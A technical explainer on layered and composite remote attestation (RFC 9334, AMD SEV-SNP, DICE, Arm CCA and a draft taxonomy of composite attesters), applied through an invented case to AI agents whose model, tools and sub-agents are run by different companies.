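# Layered and composite attestation for AI agents whose parts have different operators

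## What remote attestation establishes and who takes part

Remote attestation lets one computer show another, over a network, which software it is running. A bank might use it to refuse transactions with a system that is not in a known good state, and a healthcare provider might use it before sending out patient records. Both examples come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which supplies the field's common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334. It is an Informational document that describes an architecture and defines terms but does not specify a protocol.

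It was written mostly with devices in mind, such as routers, phones and laptops. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do and calls other software to do it. Agents are harder to attest because their parts may run on machines that belong to several companies.

### Measuring and signing

A Measurement is a cryptographic hash of code, configuration or data, recorded before the machine uses it. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. So if two hashes match, the inputs were the same.

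On its own a hash is only a number, and anyone can send a number. What gives it weight is the part of the machine that computes and signs it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that can attest to the code inside it, and whose memory the machine's own operator cannot read or silently alter. AMD's version for whole virtual machines, SEV-SNP, is a convenient one to follow. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the vendor Confidential.ai, describe what happens at launch. A separate processor on the AMD chip, the Secure Processor, takes the machine's initial memory one page at a time and updates a running digest:

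new digest = SHA-384(current digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

Each step includes the result of the one before, so changing a single byte or the order of the pages changes the final digest. When the virtual machine later requests a report, the Secure Processor writes this digest into the report and signs it with a key derived from the firmware version and secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture. The hypervisor, the program a cloud company uses to run its customers' virtual machines, cannot access that key.

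### A system's word about itself

A simpler method is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this with several open language models. The models could name their family and developer, but direct questions about size or compression succeeded less than 5% of the time. The models' answers often changed when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) identified them as LLaMA, made by Meta.

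A provider's claim about which model it runs can be weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 45.83% failed a check that compares a model's answers with the known behavior of the advertised model. The check is probabilistic and the resellers operated in a grey market, so the figure can't be generalized to mainstream providers. It does show that customers who see only the answers have trouble telling which model produced them.

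A signed log of an agent's actions doesn't prove which model was running. Sokolov's preprint *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that the signature proves only that a key held by the agent's software made the record. If the operator swaps the underlying model, the log is still well formed and correctly signed, because the system being checked produces its own evidence. Sokolov proposes tying each log entry to a report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores Measurements in registers and signs them on request. In a small trial, his checker accepted a good report, flagged one with a changed model digest, detected a replayed old report, and rejected a forged log entry attached to a valid report. The trial used a software-emulated TPM and a stand-in digest instead of a real model, so it supports the protocol but doesn't test it on real hardware.

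Checks inside the agent's own software are a form of self-report, however careful they are. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved values just before each run, and refuses the run if any of them differ. The paper states that these are plain comparisons made in the same process, not signed reports. They protect a company against tampering with its agent, but an outsider who relied on them would still be taking the company's word. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attestation as a verifiable claim that a counterparty can use without taking the company's word.

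### A purchase with five companies

The following invented case makes the difficulty concrete.

- Firm A runs a purchasing agent. Its orchestrating code and system prompt sit in a confidential virtual machine (one inside a TEE) on AMD hardware in a rented cloud.
- Provider B serves the language model that the agent consults, on a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs.
- Firm C runs a price-lookup tool on ordinary hardware.
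- Firm D runs a sub-agent that negotiates terms, in an Intel TEE.
- Supplier E receives an order from the agent and must decide whether to accept it.

### Roles and messages

RFC 9334 describes roles, and one organisation can hold several. The system under examination is the Attester. Inside it, an Attesting Environment collects claims about a Target Environment and signs or otherwise protects them. The two must be isolated well enough that the target cannot forge claims about itself. In Firm A's case, the Secure Processor is the Attesting Environment and the contents of the virtual machine are the Target Environment. An Attesting Environment can extend beyond one chip. A TPM stores values but does not collect them, so Birkholz and colleagues count the TPM together with whatever feeds it as the Attesting Environment. Attesting Environments can also be stacked, each measuring the next before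 starting it, as in the DICE scheme for devices.

The signed claims are Evidence. A Verifier appraises them and issues an Attestation Result, on which a Relying Party acts. The remaining roles feed those two:

| Role | What it produces | In the purchase, for Firm A's part |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence | Firm A's virtual machine and the chip under it |
| Endorser | Endorsements: signed statements that an Attester can measure and sign reliably | AMD |
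| Reference Value Provider | Reference Values: what the Verifier should expect to find | Firm A, or someone who rebuilds its software |
| Verifier Owner | the policy for judging Evidence | whoever runs the Verifier |
| Verifier | Attestation Results | a service that Supplier E accepts |
| Relying Party Owner | the policy for using Attestation Results | Supplier E's management |
| Relying Party | a decision | Supplier E's ordering system |

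The right-hand column is an application of these roles; RFC 9334 itself does not deal with AI agents.

Every signature has to lead back to a trust anchor, which is a key that somebody has decided in advance to accept. Supplier E would store the Verifier's key as a trust anchor, and the Verifier would store AMD's root key. Supplier E then does not need to understand AMD's report format or keep track of AMD's firmware, because a Verifier can translate vendor-specific Evidence into a vendor-neutral result. But E does depend on the Verifier. A cautious Relying Party can ask the Verifier to attest itself before accepting anything it signs.

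### One exchange, from launch to decision

Suppose Supplier E wants to check Firm A's part before looking at the order. With the hardware that Asad and colleagues describe, the exchange would run like this.

1. The cloud company's host loads Firm A's virtual machine. The Secure Processor hashes each page on the way in and fixes the final digest before the machine starts.
2. The Verifier sends a nonce, a random challenge that makes an old report useless as an answer.
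3. Code in the virtual machine hashes the nonce together with the public key of its encrypted connection. It hands the hash to the Secure Processor, which leaves room in each report for 64 bytes of the machine's choosing. The hash will show that the report is new and that the connection ends inside this machine.
4. The Secure Processor signs the report, about a kilobyte long, and the virtual machine passes it on as Evidence.
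5. The Verifier fetches AMD's certificate for that particular chip and firmware version, follows the signatures up to the root key it already holds, looks for revoked certificates and checks the report's signature. It has to hold its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a false one.
6. A valid signature proves only that genuine AMD hardware made the report. The Verifier therefore compares the Measurement with the Reference Value, the firmware with the oldest version it accepts, and the 64 bytes with the hash it expects. It also checks that debugging is off.
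7. The Verifier signs an Attestation Result. Supplier E's ordering system, which by default treats the Attester as non-compliant, checks the Verifier's signature and applies its own policy, for instance a limit on the value of orders it will take from an attested agent.

### What a good result shows

Supplier E now knows that a genuine AMD chip with known firmware made the report, that the virtual machine started from one particular set of bytes, and that this machine supplied the hash in step 3. It does not know whether anyone has broken into the machine since launch, or whether the code is correct, because an image with a back door also gets an accurate Measurement.

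The measurement may also cover less than Supplier E assumes. In a typical SEV-SNP launch, the digest covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial ramdisk and the processor's starting state. It leaves out disks that the machine mounts later and code that it downloads. If Firm A keeps its system prompt in a file on an ordinary disk, a good result doesn't verify the prompt. To cover the prompt, Firm A would have to build it into the measured image, have the measured kernel check the disk against a known hash, or have measured code put a hash of the prompt into the 64 bytes.

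If the Reference Value comes from Firm A, Supplier E learns that Firm A is running the image it registered. This rules out a quiet swap but does not show what the image does. To learn that, someone independent has to read the source code, compile it and get the same hash, which is rarely possible at present. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 TEE deployments from a public list of projects and two cloud marketplaces. Only 27 offered both source code and a reference to compare against. The researchers could reproduce the Measurement for ten, and for three of those they needed information from the developers that was not public. For the other 91%, an outsider can match the hash but cannot connect it to any code that a person has read.

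Code that is open to public inspection may still do its job badly. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran an agent inside a TEE with an open-source guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs. Their verification caught every simulated attack, including altered guardrail code in 10 of 10 trials and altered responses in 100 of 100. But in a test on chat messages, one guardrail flagged only 54% of the unsafe ones, and a malicious developer could study the public code to find ways around it. The proof shows that the guardrail ran, and they warn developers not to advertise it as proof of safety. Their agent also got its answers from a language model on a third party's servers, and they leave the person checking the proof to decide whether to trust that service.

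SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a cloud company that runs the hypervisor, but on the assumption that the same company, as owner of the building, won't physically attack the running machine. Researchers have shown practical physical attacks on current TEEs. Others chained firmware flaws to extract the secret behind the signing keys from one generation of AMD chips, which is enough to forge reports on affected chips. A patch has since blocked their entry point. Birkholz and colleagues note that a Verifier may accept only devices in a secure place, such as its owner's premises. Supplier E doesn't have that option because every machine in the purchase belongs to someone else. If Provider B owns its servers, E's checks on B depend on B not attacking them physically.

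### The question and three answers

All of this concerned only Firm A's part. Provider B's server would produce two reports, a signed quote from the Intel side and a separate report from the NVIDIA GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes. To judge the GPU report, the Verifier in *EnclaveX* (2026) relies on NVIDIA's own services for revocation status and reference values. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), Intel hardware like Firm D's has registers for measuring software after launch, and SEV-SNP hardware like Firm A's has no equivalent. Firm C has no Attesting Environment, so any statement it signs about its tool would be a self-report.

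Supplier E must decide on one order using several pieces of evidence of unequal strength, one of which is only a promise. Three views have emerged on whether RFC 9334's models for devices built in layers or from several components can give it good grounds for that decision. Most of the writing on agents specifically consists of preprints and individual Internet-Drafts from 2025 and 2026. Individual Internet-Drafts are proposals that anyone may submit to the IETF and that no working group has adopted.

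- The agent is already a composite attester, an Attester made of several Attesters, and the existing architecture covers it.
- The architecture stands but needs new claims about models, tools and actions, since, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues, knowing that an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it.
- Each operator should vouch for its own part, and Supplier E should decide which operators it is willing to believe.

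## Layered attestation and DICE

The view that an agent is already a composite attester draws on models that RFC 9334 describes for devices. The simplest is layered attestation, in which each layer of a machine measures the next before starting it.

### From ROM to kernel

Birkholz and colleagues explain layered attestation with a device that has a BIOS in read-only memory (ROM), a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The ROM code runs first, hashing the bootloader and recording the hash before starting it. The bootloader then does the same for the kernel. The resulting Evidence contains two sets of claims, one about the bootloader, signed by the ROM code, and one about the kernel, signed by the bootloader. No lower layer can measure the ROM code, so the Verifier relies on an Endorser for claims about it.

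The bootloader starts as a Target Environment, and once the ROM code has measured it, it becomes the Attesting Environment for the next component. Engineers sometimes call this handover "staging". The kernel can then measure an application and add a third set of claims.

A layer must not be able to alter the claims about itself. Suppose an attacker replaces the bootloader. The replacement can start a malicious kernel, report the hash of a good one, and sign that report with a valid signature. The Verifier catches this only because the ROM code has already recorded the replacement's hash, which doesn't match the approved one. If the replacement could overwrite that record with the approved hash, the Verifier would accept its false report about the kernel.

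Birkholz and colleagues give two remedies. The ROM code can sign the claims, or it can store them where later code can't tamper with them. A TPM works the second way. Its registers accept a new value only by hashing it together with the old contents, so later code can add to the record but can't remove its own hash.

### One secret per layer

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) gives every layer its own secret and signing key. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that also specifies the TPM, developed it. According to the group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation*, DICE needs very little extra silicon, which suits small devices that have no room for a separate security chip.

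The Trusted Computing Group set out the layered scheme in its *DICE Layering Architecture* of July 2020. Its *DICE Attestation Architecture*, a draft released for public review on 23 July 2026, still refers to that edition and adds detail on how to express Evidence.

DICE starts from a Unique Device Secret (UDS). According to slides from Trusted Firmware (2022), an open-source firmware project, the device receives or creates this value early in its life, and only the DICE engine can read it. At power-on, the engine measures the first layer of changeable code, combines the measurement with the UDS to get a new secret, blocks further access to the UDS and starts the layer. The new secret is called the Compound Device Identifier (CDI) and, despite its name, has to stay private.

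Each later layer repeats the step, using its own CDI where the engine used the UDS. The patent *Attestation with a quantified trusted computing base* gives the rule of the Layering Architecture as follows, where H is a hash function and || means "joined to":

CDI(n) = H( CDI(n−1) || code(n) )

For layer 0, the UDS takes the place of CDI(n−1). Because H is one-way, a layer can't use its own CDI to compute the CDI of the layer below. The same code gives the same secret each time a device starts, but a different secret on another device.

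According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, each layer computes the next layer's CDI from its own CDI and the next layer's code and configuration. It also uses its own private key to sign a certificate for the next layer's public key. It must erase its CDI and private key before handing over control, so an attacker who compromises the kernel can read the kernel's secret in memory but not the bootloader's.

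The certificates use X.509, the format also used to secure ordinary web connections. The 2026 draft defines an extension that carries the next layer's hash, vendor, version and security version number, along with flags for conditions such as debug mode. Anything that feeds into the CDI must also appear in the Evidence. Otherwise, a layer's code and key could change while its certificate still described the old version.

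### What happens when one layer changes

A small calculation shows how a change in one layer affects the layers above it. The example device has start-up firmware as layer 0, a bootloader as layer 1 and a kernel as layer 2, and its device secret is 41. Instead of using a real hash, each step multiplies the previous secret by 5, adds the layer's measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Anyone could reverse this rule, so it would be useless for security, but it passes changes upward the way DICE does.

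| Layer | Approved measurement | Secret | Measurement with altered bootloader | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, firmware | 12 | 23 | 12 | 23 |
| 1, bootloader | 30 | 48 | 31 | 49 |
| 2, kernel | 55 | 4 | 55 | 9 |

The kernel is byte for byte the same in both cases, but its secret changes from 4 to 9. Its key pair also changes, and the kernel can no longer decrypt data it encrypted under the old secret.

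TPM designers can assign different boot stages to different registers, so that a change in one stage doesn't change the values recorded for the others. In DICE, even a legitimate bootloader update changes every secret in the layers above it. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE* derives one Compound Device Identifier (CDI) for attestation and another for sealing, which means encrypting data so that only the same device in a permitted state can read it.

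The spread of changes also helps a device recover from a leak. Vlasceanu (2023) points out in a presentation on DICE that if faulty code leaks its secret, an update gives the device new ones. Whoever has the old secret can still pose as the old version, so the Verifier has to stop accepting that version. To support this, the 2026 draft lets a revocation list name a measurement instead of a single certificate, so one entry can revoke every certificate issued for the faulty code.

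### How a Verifier walks the chain

1. The Verifier starts from the manufacturer's key, which it already holds as a trust anchor, and checks the certificate for layer 0's key.
2. It checks layer 0's signature on the certificate for layer 1, then compares the hash, version and flags in it with its Reference Values.
3. It uses layer 1's key to check the certificate for layer 2, and so on to the top.
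4. It checks that the top layer has signed a nonce, since anyone can copy a set of old certificates.

The order of the checks matters because the altered bootloader in the example can certify any kernel hash with the key that belongs to secret 49, and the signature will be valid. The Verifier has already rejected the chain at step 2, because layer 0 recorded 31 and the Reference Value is 30.

The chain of attestation has to end at something the Verifier trusts without evidence. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the DICE engine may receive updates that the CDI does not reflect, so a Verifier can only trust them. The 2026 draft makes the broader point that part of any machine's trustworthiness comes from design reviews, audits of the manufacturing process and physical security, which signatures cannot replace.

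### Arm's two keys

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a current design with exactly two layers. Its confidential virtual machines, called realms, are isolated from the host's hypervisor. *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token* (Frost, Fossati and Mandyam, March 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, describes CCA's Evidence.

The lower layer is an isolated hardware subsystem that holds measurements of the platform's firmware. The upper layer is the Realm Management Monitor, firmware that manages the realms and measures each one's initial memory. CCA has a "delegated" mode, in which each layer's claims carry a signature from a different key:

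- The hardware derives a key pair, the Realm Attestation Key, and passes it to the monitor over a trusted channel.
- The monitor hashes the public half and sends the hash to the hardware in the place where a nonce would normally go.
- The hardware puts that hash into a platform token, next to the firmware measurements, and signs the token with its own Platform Attestation Key.
- When software in a realm asks for Evidence, the monitor writes a realm token containing the Verifier's nonce, the realm's measurements and the public Realm Attestation Key. It signs this token with the private half.

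The Verifier receives both tokens. It must hash the public key in the realm token and confirm that the result matches the nonce in the platform token. This check would fail if the tokens came from different machines. The Verifier also needs expected values for both layers, as the IETF's *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026) sets out.

The monitor holds the Realm Attestation Key and uses it to sign claims about the workload. The workload never holds the key, so a realm cannot rewrite its own initial measurement. After launch, software inside the realm can add measurements to four other registers. Malicious software could add false ones, so the Verifier first checks the initial measurement to identify the software that added them.

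CCA also allows a "direct" mode without the second key. The monitor hashes its claims about the realm, and the hardware includes that hash in its own signed token, so one signature covers both layers.

In delegated mode, the Verifier's nonce appears only in the realm token. Islet, an open-source implementation, fetches the platform token once and reuses it in every response because fetching it each time would be slow. A response can therefore pair a new realm token with a much older platform token. That is acceptable for firmware that changes only at a restart, but a stored token would not show a change made while the machine was running.

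*Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft, classifies both DICE and delegated CCA under a relation called "depends-on". The upper attester cannot be more trustworthy than the one it depends on.

### What the chain depends on

Both schemes work because a lower layer launches the upper one, or controls its launch. The lower layer can therefore hash the exact code that is about to run before that code can interfere, and it can refuse to continue. In the 2026 DICE draft, a layer that finds the next one in an abnormal state may withhold its CDI, which leaves the next layer unable to produce the keys a Verifier expects.

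As with SEV-SNP, the guarantee covers only the moment of launch. If an attacker changes the kernel in memory an hour later, it keeps the secret and certificate it received at launch. The 2026 draft includes a flag, "notRuntimeMeasured", that lets a layer declare that the next layer is not measured after it is loaded.

### Firm A's own machine

None of these specifications deals with AI agents, so applying them to Firm A's host is an inference from how they work on devices. The natural chain would run from the chip's firmware to the virtual machine's firmware and kernel, then to the runtime (the interpreter and libraries that execute the agent), the agent's code and finally its system prompt. The chip measures the virtual machine's initial contents as they are loaded, and Firm A controls the launch of everything inside the machine, so the launch assumption holds at every layer.

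What today's hardware measures is only part of this. The table uses the SEV-SNP launch that Asad and colleagues describe.

| Layer | What could measure it | Coverage today |
|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | the chip | the report gives the version, and the signing key depends on it |
| Virtual machine firmware, kernel, initial ramdisk | AMD's Secure Processor | the launch digest covers them in a typical setup |
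| Runtime | the kernel or the ramdisk | only if Firm A builds it into the image or has the kernel check its disk |
| Agent code | the kernel or the runtime | the same condition |
| System prompt | the agent code or the runtime | only if Firm A adds it |

The Linux Plumbers Conference slides propose a DICE chain for the second row, in which the virtual machine's firmware measures the Grub2 bootloader and Grub2 measures Linux. Extending the chain to the prompt would take further engineering. The kernel can keep its keys from an ordinary program, but a runtime usually shares a process with the agent code it runs. It therefore cannot hide a key from that code, and a claim it signs about the code is worth little more than the code's own report about itself. Firm A would do better to have the kernel measure the runtime, the code and the prompt together as one layer.

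If Firm A made the prompt a layer of its own, every edit would change the agent's secret and its key. Supplier E would see a new certificate after each change of wording, which would be a nuisance unless E wanted to approve prompts. A hash of the prompt also leaves out everything the agent reads later, such as price lists and messages from other agents. The view that agents need new claims raises the question of whether a hash is the right claim for prompts or model weights at all.

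Layered attestation can miss components even inside one computer. Suppose Firm A adds a GPU to its own host and assigns it to the virtual machine. The GPU has its own firmware, which the virtual machine did not start. The IETF's *EAT DA* (2026), a draft on devices assigned to confidential virtual machines, therefore requires the device to supply its own Evidence, and a third-party Verifier to authenticate it, before the virtual machine accepts the device into its trusted base.

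### Where Firm A's chain stops

Firm A does not launch Provider B's model. B's server started from B's firmware, probably long before A's agent called it, and may be answering other customers at the same time. Firm D's sub-agent likewise runs in an enclave that D started. B's server and D's enclave are therefore attesters alongside A's chain rather than layers within it.

Operator A can't simply extend its DICE chain to include operator B's server. To make that server the next layer, A would have to compute H( CDI(A) || code(B) ) and deliver the result to the server before it started. The computation would require B's code and model weights, which B has commercial reasons to keep private. A would also then hold B's secret and could forge Evidence in B's name. That does no harm on a single device, where every upper layer already depends completely on the one below, but it does between two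 companies.

Whether layered attestation can cover a piece of software depends on who starts it, regardless of who wrote it. If Firm D delivered its sub-agent as a program and A ran it inside its own virtual machine, a layer under A's control could measure the program before it started. A firm can deliver a model this way too. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to devices that have passed attestation. Layering could cover B's model if B agreed to release it to A on those terms, but it can't cover a model that B serves from its own machines.

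### Checking B before every call

Firm A could instead check B's Evidence before each call. A's agent would send a nonce, receive the Intel quote and the GPU report, have a Verifier judge them, and send its request only if they passed. If B's quote covers the key of the encrypted connection, the machine that receives the request is the one A checked. If A's own measured image includes the checking code, Supplier E could infer from A's Evidence that the agent's code is built to check before every call.

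The reply is partly right, since a purchasing agent that makes these checks is safer than one that doesn't. But the checks don't make B a layer of A. B's launch Measurement describes how B's machine started, and later registers add only what B's software records. Once A's request has arrived, that software could load different weights or pass the request on to another server. A could rule this out by reading the code behind B's Measurement and confirming that the code doesn't allow it, but Wilde and colleagues found that outsiders can seldom match a Measurement to source code.

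The 2026 DICE draft recommends that Evidence include the period in which a change could have escaped detection. For a kernel that a bootloader has just measured, that period begins at launch. For B's server, from A's perspective, it is all the time since the last check. Checking more often shortens the period, but some time always passes between the check and the end of B's answer.

A bootloader that refuses to start a kernel prevents it from running, but if Firm A refuses to call B, B's server keeps running and A protects only its own data for that call.

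The gap is wider with Firm D because a negotiation can take many messages. If Firm A checks D's enclave before the first message, it learns what the enclave contained when the negotiation began. By the time the sub-agent returns a price, it may have called services at companies A has never heard of.

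## Composite attesters and how their evidence is joined

Provider B's server and Firm D's enclave start independently of Firm A's agent, so they can't be layers in A's chain. RFC 9334 has another model, the composite device, for systems whose parts start on their own. A Verifier has to appraise all the smaller entities in a composite device to decide whether the whole is trustworthy.

### The router examples

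One example in RFC 9334 is a carrier-grade router, a chassis with slots for separate modules. Each slot has its own Attesting Environment, such as a TEE, which collects claims about how that slot booted and turns them into Evidence. Only the main slot, the Lead Attester, can communicate with the Verifier. The other slots, the Component Attesters, send their Evidence to the main slot over links inside the router, and the main slot passes all the Evidence to the Verifier.

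The other example is a multi-chassis router, in which several of these routers work together as one logical router. One is the main router, and the Verifier can reach the others only through it. Each Component Attester here is a complete router with its own slots, so a composite can contain other composites. Its parts can also be in separate boxes, since Birkholz and colleagues allow Evidence to travel over internal links or network connections.

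The Lead Attester also produces Evidence about the layout of the whole device, while each Component Attester reports only on its own module. RFC 9334 gives no example of a layout claim, but a Verifier needs one to tell whether any module's Evidence is missing. Suppose a router has four occupied slots, and an attacker has modified the card in slot 4. The main slot, slot 1, sends valid Evidence for slots 1, 2 and 3 but none for slot 4. The Verifier can detect the omission only if it also has a signed statement that four slots are occupied.

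The main slot's list of occupied slots is only as reliable as the main slot itself. A compromised main slot could falsely report that three slots are occupied, so the Verifier has to appraise the Lead Attester's own software before accepting the list.

### What the RFC left vague

Richardson and colleagues note that this description leaves unclear whether each Attesting Environment signs the Evidence it generates. They also find it unclear whether the Lead Attester judges the components' Evidence with its own Verifier or passes it on for someone else to judge. RFC 9334 permits an internal Verifier, in which case the external Verifier acts as a Relying Party toward it.

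The answers determine how much the outside Verifier has to trust without checking. If a line card signs its own Evidence, the main slot can't alter it unnoticed. If the main slot signs for the card, or sends only a verdict, the Verifier has to trust the main slot. Richardson, Birkholz and Deshpande write in *Composite Attesters*, their slides for the IETF's 124th meeting, that the single diagram in RFC 9334 is accurate but doesn't show the variety of real arrangements, and that this has made it hard for people to communicate.

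Their remedy is a taxonomy that so far has seven classes, with higher numbers for more complex arrangements. Components can be combined in unlimited ways, so the March 2026 draft also has a small diagram language for describing arrangements that fit none of the classes.

The taxonomy has no official standing. Draft 04, from March 2026, is an individual proposal whose security and privacy sections contain only placeholder letters. It is the last numbered version to include the classes. On 30 August 2026 Richardson and colleagues replaced it with draft 05, a short "tombstone" that directs readers to the working group's wiki. A wiki page can change without a new numbered draft, so anyone who cites a class by number should also give the version. The descriptions below follow draft 04.

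| Class | Who signs | Who judges the components | What reaches the outside Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the Lead Attester only | the outside Verifier | one signed report with separate claims for each component |
| 1 | every component | the outside Verifier | everyone's Evidence |
| 2 | every component, and the lead's own Verifier for its results | a Verifier inside the Lead Attester | the lead's Evidence and Attestation Results for the components |
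| 3B | every component | other Verifiers, which the outside Verifier consults | everyone's Evidence |
| 3P | every component, and external Verifiers for their results | external Verifiers, which the Lead Attester consults | the lead's Evidence and Attestation Results for the components |
| 4 | two Attesting Environments in one Attester | the outside Verifier | Evidence about one target |
| 5 | depends on the mixture | depends on the mixture | a mixture of the above |

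### Class 0

In class 0 the Lead Attester can read all of its components' memory. Older expansion buses such as ISA and classic PCI worked this way. A video card or disk controller carried a little code in a ROM chip, and the main processor could read that chip directly. The Lead Attester hashes the components' ROMs and its own boot ROM, then signs one report containing the hashes. The components sign nothing. Richardson and colleagues concede that the composite model adds unnecessary complexity for many such machines.

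The model reduces the number of Reference Values a Verifier has to keep. Suppose a PC maker supports five video cards, four disk controllers and three network cards. If the machine combines all its measurements into one hash, the Verifier needs 60 Reference Values, one for each combination. If the report lists the components separately, the Verifier needs 12.

Class 0 doesn't work on modern connections such as PCIe, USB and Thunderbolt, where the main processor can't directly access a component's memory. The processor has to send requests, and the component's firmware can control the response. Malicious firmware could therefore send the Lead Attester a clean copy of the expected code. A GPU connects over PCIe, so it needs its own Attesting Environment.

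### Class 1

In class 1, every component has an Attesting Environment and produces its own signed Evidence. The Lead Attester adds its own Evidence and forwards the bundle without appraising any of it. RFC 9334's diagram shows this arrangement. The slides' example is a router with line cards from a single vendor, so one Verifier can appraise them all. The set of cards varies, and the operator can add one while the router is running.

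Draft 04 leaves the central mechanism of Class 1 undecided, and its diagram has a question mark where the binding between the reports should be. Richardson and colleagues also ask whether the Lead Attester's key should sign the whole bundle, only the lead's own claims, or both. If it signs only the lead's claims, an attacker on the network could swap one line card's report for a valid report from another router, and every signature would still be correct.

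A February 2026 working copy, also by Richardson and colleagues, describes two ways to close this gap: the Lead Attester can sign the whole collection, or the individual reports can carry cryptographic links to one another. The working copy also says that the Lead Attester may sometimes have no Evidence of its own. This fits poorly with RFC 9334, because without the lead's Evidence nothing reports the layout, and the Verifier would need another source for the number of components to expect.

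### Class 2

In class 2, the Lead Attester runs a Verifier. Each component sends its Evidence to the lead, whose Verifier compares it with Reference Values and Endorsements and issues an Attestation Result. The lead then includes these results with its own Evidence. For a router, an outside Verifier would receive Evidence for the main slot and an Attestation Result for each line card, so it wouldn't need Reference Values for the cards.

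The remote Verifier does need a reason to accept the inside Verifier's verdicts. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the inside Verifier can be a Target Environment, so that the lead's Evidence includes a Measurement of it. Their claim that the remote Verifier can then "fully trust" the inside Verifier's work is too strong. A Measurement of the program shows which Verifier ran, but not which Reference Values it used unless the Measurement covers those too. A correct program with an outdated list of Reference Values will approve outdated firmware.

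The key that signs the verdicts may sit in the same Attesting Environment as the key that signs the lead's Evidence, or in a different one, such as a separate TEE. A separate TEE gives some protection if an attacker breaks into the rest of the lead. The diagram also leaves open whether the Lead Attester stands in front of the components, and whether the roles of Lead Attester, Relying Party and Verifier should be drawn as separate entities. The slides add that the final Attestation Result for the lead might not mention the components.

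### Classes 3B and 3P

Both classes use Verifiers outside the device to evaluate its components. The letters stand for the background-check and passport models, which differ in who contacts the Verifier.

In class 3B, as in class 1, the Lead Attester forwards all the Evidence. The outside Verifier, called the Lead Verifier, can't judge all of it, so it sends the components' Evidence to Component Verifiers and gets Attestation Results back. According to the slides, this arrangement is expected in machines with parts from several vendors, such as GPUs and neural processors. A GPU's manufacturer knows what the firmware's measurements should be, while the company that made the main processor may not.

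Draft 04 leaves several points about class 3B open:

- The authors have written "DEBATE" beside the statement that component Evidence stays outside the Lead Attester's own Evidence. They are firmer that the lead's Evidence must describe how each component is attached.
- The slides ask how the Lead Verifier chooses a Component Verifier, and call this a problem for every background-check arrangement.
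- The components treat the Lead Verifier as a Relying Party and may encrypt their Evidence, so the Lead Verifier might be forwarding reports that it can't read.

In class 3P the Lead Attester itself sends the components' Evidence to the other Verifiers, receives signed Attestation Results and includes those in the Evidence it produces. According to the slides, the results could use selective disclosure, which hides some details but leaves them open to an audit. The Lead Verifier then checks whether it trusts the Verifier that assessed each component, whether the component is properly connected to the lead, and whether the number of components is right.

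Richardson and colleagues illustrate the last check with a car in which each wheel is a component. Four good wheels are normal, but a car with only three isn't trustworthy. A fifth may be fine if it is in the spare holder. A flat spare might be a concern, but the car can still be driven. The Lead Verifier therefore needs rules about how the components are arranged as well as a verdict on each one.

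The bundles in classes 2 and 3P look alike because both contain the lead's Evidence and results for the components. In class 2, a Verifier inside the device judges the device's own components and signs the results, while in class 3P an external Verifier does both. Classes 1 and 3B also send the same kind of bundle as each other, and differ only in what happens after it arrives. An engineer therefore can't tell from the message format alone who will judge the components or who already has.

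### Classes 4 and 5

Unlike the other classes, Class 4 has only one Target Environment, and two Attesting Environments collect claims about it. The draft's example, which is marked for clarification, is a desktop computer whose processor has built-in attestation and whose maker also requires a TPM. One Attesting Environment signs partial Evidence and passes it to the other, which prepares the final version.

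The Attesting Environment that prepares the final Evidence has to check the other's signature first. Otherwise it becomes what Richardson and colleagues call a "signing fool", which signs anything it receives. They say this check can use a locally stored credential, and they specify elsewhere in the draft that checking a signature alone doesn't count as appraisal. The Attesting Environment can therefore confirm where the partial Evidence came from without deciding whether the software it describes is acceptable. A Verifier or Relying Party may also send its request to whichever of the two environments can report on the part it needs information about.

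Class 5 is any mixture of the other classes. For example, a server could have network cards that one vendor's Verifier judges and a GPU whose results the server fetched in advance. A machine's class can also change after it ships if someone adds or replaces a component. The paper therefore advises treating some designs as mixed from the start, even if every machine ships in a simpler form.

### Layered and stacked attestation

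Richardson and colleagues contrast layered attestation with what they call stacked attestation. Layered attestation produces a single set of Evidence with claims about different layers. In stacked attestation, one Verifier's Attestation Result becomes part of the Evidence that another Verifier has to judge.

An arrangement is stacked rather than layered when someone other than the Verifier has already compared the claims about at least one part with Reference Values. The number of signatures doesn't determine this. A chain of DICE certificates has a signature for every layer, and Arm's delegated mode produces two tokens signed with different keys, but both are layered because the Verifier receives the claims about the firmware and makes the comparison itself.

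The draft lists classes 2, 3B and 3P as stacked. This is puzzling for class 3B, because the diagram shows the Lead Attester sending only a flat bundle of raw Evidence. Most likely, the stacking happens later, among the Verifiers, when the Lead Verifier gets results from the Component Verifiers.

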